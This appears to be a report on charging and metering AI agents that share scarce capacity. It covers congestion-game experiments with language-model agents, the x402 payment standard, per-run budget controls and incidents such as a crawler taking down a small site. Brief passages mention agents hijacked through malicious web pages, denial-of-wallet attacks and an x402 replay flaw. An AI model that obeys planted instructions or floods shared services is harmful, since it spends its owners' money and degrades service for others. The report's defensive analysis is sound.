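The I-405 results suggest that tolls may deter drivers better when signs also show travel times. The formula there rounds tolls to the nearest 25 cents, so drivers in almost identical traffic sometimes face different prices. Cook and Li used these differences, among other evidence, to estimate that the average driver would pay about $20 to save an hour, which implies that a higher toll deters drivers when the time saved stays the same. Signs at some entrances show travel times for both the toll lanes and the free lanes, so drivers there have less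 need to guess the time saved from the price.

Advice about where to go can backfire, however. In *Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025), groups of five people chose repeatedly between a shared resource that lost value as it became crowded and an alternative of uncertain value. When the alternative was poor, the best number of people on the shared resource was two. Private recommendations designed to produce that number raised use from 1.7 people to 2.5, because some people who were told to stay away used the resource anyway, betting that the others would obey. A fixed fee lowered use from 2.0 people to 1.4, which was too low for this case, but it also reduced use when the alternative was good and nobody should have chosen the shared resource.

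An agent that can't observe the load directly could misread a price the way the Minnesota drivers did. It might take a rising fee as a sign that others have found something valuable, or hurry to act before the next increase. Experiments are needed to show how AI agents react to forecasts of crowding, but if the current load and waiting time were published next to the fee, agents at least wouldn't have to guess them from the price.

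### When a fine becomes a price

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described another way a charge can backfire in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). In 1998 they followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. Some parents regularly collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late.

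Within a few weeks, lateness had settled at about twice its earlier level, with no similar rise at the four centres that had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late as often as they had while it was in force.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. Or parents may not have known what the centre would do if they were often late, such as refusing to keep the child. In that case, they would have learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild, and they would still have known this after the fine ended. The experiment doesn't show that a large fine would have failed.

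The first explanation depends on guilt, which an ordinary program doesn't have. A language model that follows a written rule against excessive requests might still treat them as permitted once there is a fee for them, although the day-care study isn't evidence of that. The second explanation requires only that users learn from the rules. A firm that restrains its agents because it fears losing its account would learn from a small surcharge that it can flood the platform and only have to pay. The operator can prevent this by charging for ordinary use and keeping suspension as the penalty for flooding.

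## Experiments with AI agents that share scarce capacity

Researchers have begun testing AI agents that compete for a limited resource. Most of these experiments don't charge for the resource, but they show how agents behave when capacity is short, which is what a fee would have to change. A few include a price, though in several of those the agents are simple learning programs rather than language models.

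### Requests for a fixed capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents share a system that could serve only one or two requests per round. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, every agent either requested one unit or stayed out. The agents knew the capacity, the number of agents and the number of requests in recent rounds, but they couldn't talk to each other. An agent won a point if it made a request and the system did not overload, or if it stayed out and the system did overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

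With four agents and room for two, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the rate would have been 31.25 per cent.

The coin toss is a demanding standard, because the prompt told the agents to maximise their own points, not to prevent overloads. Under these scoring rules, an agent does better by making a request if each of the others does so less than about 65 per cent of the time. Four agents making requests independently at that rate would overload the system in 57 per cent of rounds. So the small models did about as well as self-interested players choosing at random at that rate, and only the large models did clearly worse.

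Even that difference is uncertain. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in the personalities the prompts assigned and in how the agents randomised their choices. Two figures in their paper also can't both be right if they describe the same runs. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so at an overload rate of 72.5 per cent, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a behavioural group whose 42 members averaged only 21 per cent.

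Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents fail because they reason alike from the same recent history. Their formula can be used to estimate the effect in a larger population. Suppose 100 agents each make a request half the time. If they decide independently, the total number of requests typically differs from 50 by about 5. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of 0.1, it typically differs by about 16, so the operator needs far more spare capacity.

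In the runs where all three agents had the same personality, however, the paper's measure of correlation was close to the value expected from independent choices. Three "optimists" sharing one unit overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds, mainly because each made a request in almost every round. A fee could in principle lower a request rate that is too high, but it would do less about agents that all act at the same time, such as copies of one program with the same fee cap.

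Instructions alone also made a large difference. Three agents whose prompts told them to avoid crowds overloaded the system in only 25 per cent of rounds, about the same as with random choice. But agents that hold back lose out when others don't. Across all the runs, the longest streak without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds for agents that seldom made requests. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko prompted agents that shared computing power to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Language models could follow this reasoning to some extent, but the results depended on the wording, and weaker models sometimes seemed to do better than stronger ones.

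Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven agents built on very small, older models such as GPT-2. The models only predicted the next number in a series of past request totals. Ordinary code turned each prediction into a probability and tossed a weighted coin to decide whether the agent made a request. Johnson compared a population of simple coin-tossers with more elaborate populations whose agents had different models, learned from their results and, in one version, formed groups.

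When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the elaborate populations overloaded the system more often than the coin-tossers did. When capacity was well above half, the elaborate populations almost never overloaded it. But the coin-tossers had an advantage, because Johnson set their request rate to match the capacity, which the other agents didn't know. The elaborate populations also did well under abundance partly because the agents that formed groups left capacity unused, making only about three or four requests per round even when there was room for more. The "intelligence" in the title refers to these added features, so the study doesn't show that a more capable language model behaves worse.

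Neither game turned away excess requests. A hard cap that admitted two of the four agents at random would have prevented every overload, no matter how clever the agents were, but the operator would still have had to handle the refused requests.

### A warning that keeps agents on the crowded road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents a daily choice between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on that road, so it took an hour if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all chose the same road. The added time acts like a fee that rises with load. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini that saw which roads it had taken over the last five days and how long its trips had taken. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how others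 might react to the same information.

| What the agents read each day | Average trip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 minutes | almost all agents switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | smaller swings between the roads |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | close to an even split |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | about 96% stayed on one road |

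The warning discouraged agents from switching roads, even though switching would have helped them. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch. Few switched, even when the experiment ran for 100 rounds. In smaller groups of 20, the few agents that tried the empty road usually went back the next day. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip only to 86 minutes.

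The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but their trips grew by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, its average trip under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its normal reasoning setting even when they received only the tip.

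When told that a road was empty, these agents expected it to jam soon, much as drivers near Minneapolis took a high toll as a sign that the free lanes were jammed. An operator that publishes a forecast with its fee, such as a warning that prices will rise in the afternoon, could cause similar trouble if thousands of agents use the same model. Sending the forecast to only some of them may work better. In groups of 20 where agents who got no warning read the previous day's travel times, warning five agents cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95.

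Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 480 people, who played in 36 groups. Half of the people played in 12 groups without any agents. These groups split almost evenly between the roads whether they saw yesterday's travel times or the tip with the warning, and their trips averaged about 62 minutes either way. Some people usually took the less crowded road and others usually avoided it, and this variety may have kept the groups balanced.

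The other 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups of 20, all of which received the tip and the warning.

| Agents in the group | Average trip, whole group | People's trips | Agents' trips | How often people took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 65% |
| 10 | 62 minutes | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 83% |
| 15 | 71 minutes | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 91% |

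In the groups with 10 or 15 agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents left empty. They could do this without understanding the agents, just by staying with a fast road and leaving a slow one. Including people also lowered the group's average trip time, which was about 96 minutes when all 20 players were agents. But with 15 agents, the agents' trips took nearly twice as long as the people's. If the charge had been in dollars instead of minutes, the agents' principals would have paid the difference.

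### Simulated markets with a price

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (2026), an essay by Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas, describes a simulated marketplace where customers look for providers such as contractors. Messages cost almost nothing once a customer has an agent. When every customer had one, providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 per cent, and net welfare fell by 88 per cent. On those figures, for every 48 answers customers received before, they received only 10 afterwards, even though they sent five times as many requests.

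Introducing a price recovered most of the lost welfare, but the essay doesn't report how large the price was, what determined it or whether it rose with congestion. The essay describes an exchange where agents use money to show how strongly they want a match, so that not every customer has to message every provider. That sounds more like a market that makes many messages unnecessary than a fee on each message. If so, it is closer to Flashbots' proposed auction for trading bots than to Ethereum's base fee.

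The essay also doesn't specify whether language models or fixed rules determined whom to contact. GPT interpreted customers' written descriptions in some runs. But each customer's true preferences were six numerical weights, a formula scored the matches, and a match formed when its value to both sides passed a threshold, so many of the choices may have followed fixed rules. The simulation shows how cheap messages can ruin a market, but it can't show how language models respond to a fee. In an earlier experiment, Imas and Krishnan found that agents didn't form markets on their own, so an operator that wants prices would probably have to introduce them.

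In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The best models came close to the best possible result when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If a sale is worth several dollars and usually goes to the first reply, a business's agent has good reason to answer every enquiry immediately, and a fee of a few cents wouldn't change that.

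### When a price that rises with load is too low

In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) simulated programs that decide when to run household appliances. Electricity costs more when total demand is high, yet the programs concentrated appliance use in the same hours. With six households, the highest total cost was more than double the highest cost under the best central schedule. The programs learned by trial and error and contained no language model.

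In an example from the paper, two households each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour if only one is running and $10 if both are. If both start at the preferred time, each pays $500. If one starts an hour later, it saves $25, but it would pay $30 to avoid the delay, so neither changes its start time.

The delay would also save the other household $25. Together they would save $50 at a cost of $30, and they would do best if one of them waited the full ten hours. The price rises with load, but neither household pays the cost it imposes on the other.

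A rule like Ethereum's could solve this by raising the price further. Any shared price above $11 would make it worthwhile for one household to move. If the target were 5 kilowatts, two appliances running together would use double the target, and a single increase of 12.5 per cent would take the price to $11.25. But two identical programs could then both move to the later time and share the higher price again.

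Perera and colleagues instead changed what the programs learned from. A program received a bonus if it had given up some of its advantage and both its own costs and everyone else's had fallen below their recent averages. In a two-player version of the problem, the bonus led the players to take turns and reduced costs by about 25 per cent. If only one player had the bonus, both still gained, but the one without it could gain more.

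In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested a toll equal to the crowding that each agent imposes on others. Their 640 simple learning agents moved around a ring of 64 places in search of a shared resource, which some of them produced and all of them consumed. When the producers learned to seek out the richest places, they formed crowds, and the harm from the extra crowding far outweighed the benefit of better access.

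| Which agents learned | Total welfare without the toll | With the toll |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2,199 | not tested |
| Producers only | 1,759 | 2,038 |
| All agents, at the same rate | 1,977 | 2,203 |
| All agents, producers 32 times faster | 781 | 1,617 |

The toll raised welfare a lot in every case, but it didn't always restore the level that agents reached by moving at random. It covered only crowding, not the effects an agent had on others by producing or consuming the resource. The toll was also unusually accurate, because Zhang and Zhao wrote the crowding-cost formula themselves.

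Zhang and Zhao charged agents the toll only while they were learning, then fixed the agents' behaviour and measured welfare without the toll. This supports using such tolls in training, but a platform's fee has to work on agents that are already in use. A language model usually doesn't learn from each charge, so unless someone retrains it, the price can affect its choices only if it appears in the text the model reads or if the surrounding code checks it.

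### Language models facing a price

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments with agents built on Gemini Pro. The prompt gave the agents the full formula for their costs and gains. In one game, agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity, and the price per unit rose with the total of their bids. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents. If each considers only its own immediate gain, each bids 0.50, gets half the capacity and gains 0.50.

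The agents then read in their prompt that if they all cut their bids by the same proportion, they would pay less for the same shares. They began to do so. If both bid 0.10, each still gets half of the capacity but now gains 0.90. The price falls by 80 per cent while the agents use as much capacity as before.

In the other game, each agent chose how much to use, and the price per unit equalled their combined use. Each unit was worth 15. The agents started at 5 units each, which made the price 10. This time, cooperation reduced the load. By the fifth round, both agents had cut their use by a quarter, to 3.75 units, which lowered the price to 7.50 and raised each agent's gain from 25 to about 28.

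An operator worried about agents colluding should therefore prefer a price based on use, like Ethereum's base fee, to one based on bids. Agents can lower a base fee only by using less, apart from timing tricks such as alternating bursts and pauses.

This is the most direct evidence here that language models can restrain themselves in response to a price that rises with load, but it comes from an easy case. The agents had exact information about what each unit was worth, and the prompt presented the game as one in which everyone could gain. When there were more agents and they were shown only the total of everyone's choices, they behaved "somewhat erratically", although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. Their behavior also became unstable when the prompt didn't specify whether to plan for one round or many. An agent on a real platform would often have access only to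 the fee and perhaps the total load, and it wouldn't have information about how long the game would last.

### Weighing a cost, ignoring it or running out of money

A higher fee can reduce an agent's calls even if the agent never considers the price. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls per second and has a budget of $10. At $1 per thousand calls, it makes 10,000 calls in 100 seconds before the money runs out. At $2, it makes 5,000 calls in 50 seconds. The agent puts the same load on the platform at both prices while it runs, but someone who looked only at the daily totals would see calls halve when the price doubled and would estimate a price elasticity of 1.

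An agent that weighs costs would slow down or skip its least useful calls while it still had money. One that ignores costs would continue at full speed until its budget ran out or, if it had no budget, until somebody noticed the bill. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to record how fast agents make calls before their budgets run out. The difference matters most in a sudden flood of calls, when the platform may fail long before the budgets are empty.

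Yao and colleagues' agents weighed the price when the prompt told them how to calculate their gains. But under the warning, Ezaki and colleagues' agents hardly responded to a difference of more than an hour per trip, even when they could see the previous day's times. The endless loops that Hou and colleagues found in agent code also run regardless of cost.

Training may also teach agents to economise. OpenTrain, a website that catalogues AI research, describes DALA, a system in which language-model agents bid in auctions to communicate with each other. The agents learned "strategic silence" when resources were tight. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the system used 6.25 million tokens, a fraction of what leading methods used. DALA was designed for economy, so these results don't show what an ordinary agent would do if its operator introduced a fee.

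None of these studies measures whether an ordinary tool-using agent makes fewer calls when it is told what each call costs or how much money it has left. Showing the price could also have a different effect from showing the remaining budget. An agent that sees a large balance might treat it as permission to spend, while one that sees only a high price might give up on a task its principal would have paid for.

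Even a participant that understands the price may not respond much if it can afford to pay. In *Congestion-Based Slot Pricing in a Railway Auction Game* (Roungas and Meijer, 2026), train operators of different sizes compete for slots on the tracks, and the base price rises with total demand. When human experts played the game, the large operators kept making requests despite a penalty. A large company's AI agents might do the same if their budgets were big enough.

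### What a test on a real runaway would need

Yao and colleagues' second game comes closest to charging language models a fee that rises with load. However, its price responds to load immediately, whereas a base fee responds after a delay. The game also has no target load or capacity limit.

Krishnan and Imas's market comes closest to a flood, but its requests increased because more customers had agents, not because messages set off further messages. In the capacity and road games, each agent could make at most one choice per round, so 50 agents could take at most 50 actions per round. None of the experiments let agents create other agents, and none had a reproduction number that a fee could push below 1.

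A better test would run many copies of a language-model agent on a closed platform and start a cascade, for example by giving the agents a task that encourages them to delegate. Researchers could randomly assign groups to free access, a fixed price, a base fee or a hard cap. They would also need to vary whether the price appeared in the agents' prompts or only in the code that approved their calls. Running the test with one model and then with a mixture of models would show whether identical agents all hold back and return at the same time.

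The most useful measurement would be the share of follow-up actions that agents take regardless of the fee. If that share is too high, no fee can stop a cascade. Nobody seems to have measured it for any language-model agent.

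## Systems that already charge or meter AI agents

Some companies already sell data and software tools to other people's AI agents, often for less than a cent per request. Others track what their own agents spend and step in when a task gets too expensive. Prices that rise with load are still rare, but one research system uses them to decide what work to run.

### How an agent pays for a request

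x402 is a payment standard that Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, introduced in May 2025. It takes its name from 402 "Payment Required", a web status code that had long lain dormant. Agents usually pay in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs a tenth of a cent. Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes the exchange, which goes roughly like this:

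1. The agent requests the forecast.
2. The seller's server replies with the price, the address to pay and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. The agent's software signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain side, to check the payment.
5. The server prepares the forecast, and the facilitator then transfers the money.
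6. The server sends the forecast and confirms the payment.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, according to Cloudflare's *x402*, and nobody has to approve the purchase. But the seller's software must match each payment to one delivery. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes an attack in which one payment unlocks many deliveries, which would let an agent flood a service for the price of one request.

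In July 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) presented a service from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. The service lets Cloudflare's customers charge for web pages, datasets and software tools. Suggested prices include a few cents per web search and 99 cents for each support case an agent resolves. Cloudflare checks payments on its own machines, so requests without a payment need not reach the seller's server. That would spare the seller most of the work of turning agents away, though Cloudflare still has to do it.

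Cloudflare began a trial of its Monetization Gateway on 30 September. Grigera Naón's *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026) reported that the trial was a closed beta for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. The first users include Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, according to Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026).

### Who sets the price

The seller sets the price, and the agent can accept or decline it. Coinbase lists three ways to charge: a fixed amount, a charge for what the agent used up to a maximum, and a batch of payments settled later.

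A seller could also tie the price to load. PayAI's *How to Charge Different Prices for the Same Endpoint with x402* shows how to replace a fixed price with a small program that calculates the price of each request. In the example, the price is 1, 5 or 10 cents depending on the customer's tier, but the program could base it on current load instead. Aperture, a similar payment tool from Lightning Labs, can fetch its prices from a separate server.

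A seller who raised prices with load would probably have to honour each quote for a few seconds. PayAI's program runs when the agent first asks and again when it returns with payment. If the price went up in between, the signed payment would be too small and the agent would have to start again, adding requests just when the system was busy.

Sellers seem to make little use of even the simpler kinds of variable pricing. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined about 25,000 paid services in Coinbase's directory. Only 259 offered the "up to a maximum" option, and 185 of those listed the same payment address, which had never been used on Base.

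x402 payments on Base do incur a load-sensitive fee, because each one is a transaction on that blockchain. But the facilitator pays it, at an average of about a quarter of a cent by Ling and colleagues' main estimate. When Base is busy, the facilitator's costs go up and the agent's bill stays the same.

### What the payment counts show

Agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, and over 87 per cent of them were for less than 10 cents, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis cited in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

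Most of these payments probably don't come from agents buying from strangers. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21 per cent of them, the money went back to the wallet it came from or circulated in a closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of wallets that shared a source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses. Some of those groups may be companies doing internal bookkeeping for real customers. Only $188,000 demonstrably went from an apparently independent payer to a service in the directory, although the figure could be as high as $20 million.

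Faking a payment costs very little when someone else covers the transaction fee. One operator's 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the original funder. This cost the operator about $6,900. A charge of a tenth of a cent per payment would have added $31,600.

The largest facilitator began charging a small flat fee per payment on 1 January 2026. Volume started its largest sustained fall that day, from 43 million payments in December to about 12 million in January. The timing suggests that even a small fee can deter traffic of little value to the sender, but the biggest groups of wallets were winding down in the same weeks, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

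None of these counts includes agents that saw a price and left. The blockchain doesn't record refusals, so only sellers, or a middleman like Cloudflare, could log them. Until someone publishes such records, nobody can calculate a price elasticity for these agents.

### Metering agents inside a company

Companies also need to control agents that spend their own money. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, handled 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026.

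The usual control is a monthly budget for each team or access key. In a post about its open-source system TokenOps, Microsoft argues that such a budget acts too late, because the overspending run has finished by the time anyone adds up the month's costs. (A run is everything an agent and its sub-agents do for one task.) Some gateways check the budget before each call, but a single runaway can still use up the whole month's budget on the first day, and then every other agent on the same key stops too.

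TokenOps gives each run its own budget and checks it before every call. When a run has spent about 80 per cent of its budget, TokenOps switches it to a cheaper model and tells it to answer with the information it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted answer or stops the run. At the limit, it refuses all further calls until a person intervenes. Other rules catch agents that keep repeating the same action or start too many calls at once. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so the agent can't override them by arguing.

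In an early version, a research agent and a summarising agent shared a budget of $2, but each kept its own count, so together they could spend $4. Microsoft fixed this with a shared ledger. By default, however, each process reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger after the call, so agents can still overspend. If 50 sub-agents all saw 10 cents remaining and each made a 5-cent call, they would spend $2.50. A stricter setting checks the shared ledger every time, which adds a short delay.

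Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials. In one scenario, a search tool returned garbled results, which led the agent to keep searching. Average spending fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents per run, and the number of runs that finished within budget rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no controls at all, so a simple spending limit might have achieved much of this. Microsoft also says that TokenOps can't tell whether an answer is correct.

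A load-sensitive fee would hardly have mattered in these trials, since doubling the cost of a 7-cent run adds only 7 cents. But a budget per run would make an agent respond to such a fee even if the price never appeared in its model's input. If the price of every call doubled, the run would reach 80 per cent of its budget and switch to the cheaper model after half as many calls.

### A load-based price without money

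*DynBranch* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a price that rises with load to schedule work on the machines that run agents' models. An agent often waits while its model decides on the next step. DynBranch guesses that step and starts on it early, which saves time if the guess is correct but otherwise takes up processors that other requests need. In one measurement, one to three of these early jobs slowed an ordinary request by 4 to 6 per cent, and 48 slowed it by 53 per cent.

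The price of an early job is the delay it imposes on others, in milliseconds. Let p be the probability that the job turns out to be useful, G the time it would save, and C the delay it would cause at the current load. DynBranch starts the job if

p × G > (1 − p) × C

or, put another way, if p is greater than C/(G + C). Suppose a job would save 4 seconds. If it would delay others by 1 second, it needs a better than 20 per cent chance of being useful. When the machines are busy and the delay is 8 seconds, it needs 67 per cent. The rule counts the delay only for wrong guesses, presumably because the system would have had to do the work anyway if the guess was right.

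This is closer to a Pigouvian tax than Ethereum's base fee is, because the price is an estimate of the harm to others. It also reacts faster, since its measure of load rises as soon as traffic increases. That measure falls gradually, so a brief lull doesn't let in a batch of long jobs. Shen and colleagues still kept hard limits on the number of early jobs and the memory they could use.

DynBranch cut average response times by up to 32 per cent compared with the best earlier system for each type of task. Most of that came from working ahead and reusing old results, and less came from pricing. With pricing, the average response in a test with changing traffic took 8.09 seconds, 5.7 per cent less than with a fixed rule based on free machines and queue length, and 5.5 per cent less than when the system always looked for early work. In another test, pricing both the guessing and the early jobs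 led to about an eighth as many jobs as always guessing and using a fixed threshold, with no measurable loss of speed.

A load-based price can remove a lot of low-value work with little loss when the operator's own software applies it. Compliance in DynBranch is complete because no outside principal decides whether to pay. But DynBranch prices only optional work, and a runaway agent's calls would arrive as ordinary requests, which it always serves.

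### Three incidents and what a fee would have done

In November 2025, three wallets on Base began paying themselves through x402. Ling and colleagues counted about 27 million of these payments in roughly two weeks. All three wallets then stopped within two seconds of each other. Public rankings of x402 services count completed payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate their counts.

A fee that rose with Base's load would not have stopped this flood. Going by Ling and colleagues' estimate of the gas used per payment, the payments took up about 3.7 million units of gas per two-second block, when Base's target had been 50 million that June. The wallets also weren't paying the transaction fee. A flat charge of a tenth of a cent per payment, paid by the wallets, would have cost their owner about $1,800 a day from the first day, which might well have been enough to stop it.

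The second case is a resource grab. Anthropic said in July 2025 that some subscribers were running its programming agent, Claude Code, around the clock, and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 monthly plan. Extra calls cost that subscriber nothing, and one person's use is too small a share of Anthropic's traffic to push up a load-sensitive fee. Charging for each token would have made the subscriber pay from the start, even if the price did not vary with load. Anthropic instead set weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers, and let subscribers on its most expensive plans buy extra usage at its normal rates.

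The third incident involved a crawler, a simpler kind of program than an agent. TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's crawler had taken down the website of Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of people. The site had more than 65,000 product pages, each with at least three photos, and the crawler sent it tens of thousands of requests from about 600 internet addresses. The owner also expected a larger hosting bill.

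Here a fee could have worked immediately, because a crawler with no means of payment would have received only a price in reply to its first request. A crawler that could pay would have owed about $260 for the whole site at a flat tenth of a cent per file, which OpenAI could easily afford. Under Ethereum's rule with ten-second intervals, the price would have passed $1 per file after ten minutes at twice the target load. But the site would have needed a hard cap to hold the load at that level for ten minutes, and the cap would have kept it online even without a fee.

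### When the wrong person pays

A fee deters an agent only if the person who controls its behaviour feels the cost, which often doesn't happen when the bill comes later. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop on a Friday evening and makes ten calls a second at a tenth of a cent each. By Monday morning, 60 hours later, it has made 2.16 million calls at a cost of $2,160. If a load-sensitive fee had averaged five times the normal price, the same calls would cost $10,800. The principal might fix the program on Monday, but by then the platform has already handled all those calls.

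Theft makes this worse, because thieves don't pay the fee and so have no reason to use less when it rises. In 2024, the security firm Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, and estimated that a victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. Someone who hijacks an agent through a malicious web page or message also spends the owner's money. In both cases, a rising fee increases the victim's loss.

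An outsider can also run up a bill without breaking into anything, which security researchers call a "denial of wallet" attack. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent makes 20 paid calls to answer a question. Someone who sends it 10,000 pointless questions causes 200,000 calls, which cost the shop $200 at a tenth of a cent each, or $2,000 if the fee has risen tenfold. The attacker pays nothing, like the researcher who filled the mail server with attachments. Charging the person who asks would discourage these attacks, but few shops would want to charge customers for questions.

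Finally, a fee may fall on the right person and still be too small to change their behavior. Most x402 payments are for less than 10 cents, so doubling the price adds less than 10 cents to each of them. For an agent working on a $50 job, that increase would hardly matter on a single purchase, but it would matter over a thousand. A fee therefore restrains persistent polling better than it restrains a well-funded agent that needs only a few expensive calls.

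### The lesson of email postage

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested a similar remedy for junk email, in which a sender's computer would have to solve a small mathematical puzzle for every message. Each puzzle would take too little time to bother an ordinary person, but sending millions of messages would take a lot of computing time.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle would have to be in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). The first found the difficulty that would make spam unprofitable for a sender who pays for computers. The second assumed that spammers would solve the puzzles on insecure home computers they had taken over. Both gave similar answers. Laurie and Clayton then checked the result against records from a large internet provider and found that a significant number of legitimate senders could not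 have kept up their normal volume of email.

For example, if each message required a six-minute puzzle, one computer could send 240 messages a day, which is plenty for most people. A club with a single computer would need almost six weeks to send a newsletter to 10,000 members. A criminal with 100,000 hijacked computers could still send 24 million messages a day, with the computers' owners paying for the electricity.

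Fees have one advantage over computational puzzles, which is that the owner of a hijacked computer may never notice it solving puzzles but would probably notice an empty wallet. As with puzzles, though, a fee on agents that is high enough to deter someone who spends other people's money, or who profits from each message, may be too high for honest heavy users. Debin Liu and Jean Camp argued in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006) that proof of work could succeed if senders with a good record got easier puzzles, although this requires knowing who the senders are.

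### Prepaid budgets, deposits and liable owners

A prepaid budget limits an agent's spending before any bill arrives. Agents that use x402 usually spend from a wallet that a developer has filled in advance, so an agent stuck in a loop, or a thief who controls the agent, can spend only what is in the wallet. Fees that rise with load empty the wallet after fewer calls, so they work well with prepaid budgets if the budget is small compared with the damage the agent could do.

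A prepaid budget no longer limits total spending if a program refills the wallet whenever it runs low. Refilling does no harm if a person checks the spending first. Chainalysis found that about 90 per cent of the active wallets it examined received more money within 30 days, which Grigera Naón takes as a sign that developers use them for continuing work.

Budgets can also apply to single questions. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles a team of agents one at a time and tracks the remaining money. Before each call, it rules out models that the budget can't cover and limits the length of the answer. It matched the accuracy of the best competing systems and cost 82 per cent less than the strongest comparable one. Its developers trained it to account for the budget, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would behave.

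A refundable deposit can charge for harm instead of load. A software project could ask for $5 with each pull request and return the money unless the maintainers judged the contribution to be junk. The account that opened 12 pull requests to Apache DataFusion would have had to put up $60, while a careful contributor would lose nothing. But judging contributions takes some of the attention the deposit is meant to protect. Forfeited deposits should go to a third party so that maintainers don't profit from rejecting good work.

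Deposits and budgets work better if the operator knows who is responsible for an agent. A verified owner can't get a fresh allowance by splitting one agent into many accounts, and the operator can warn the owner, suspend all of the owner's agents or claim damages beyond the balance in a wallet. Cloudflare announced wallets for agents in August 2026 along with a form of identity, but *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes the identity as optional.

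Identifying an agent's owner helps least when someone has stolen the owner's credentials. The operator would then bill or suspend the victim, who may not know that anything is wrong. Holding owners liable gives them a reason to protect their credentials, but a small business can't guard against every attack. A fairer rule would limit an owner's liability to the prepaid budget until the operator has warned them, and require the operator to stop the agent when that money runs out.
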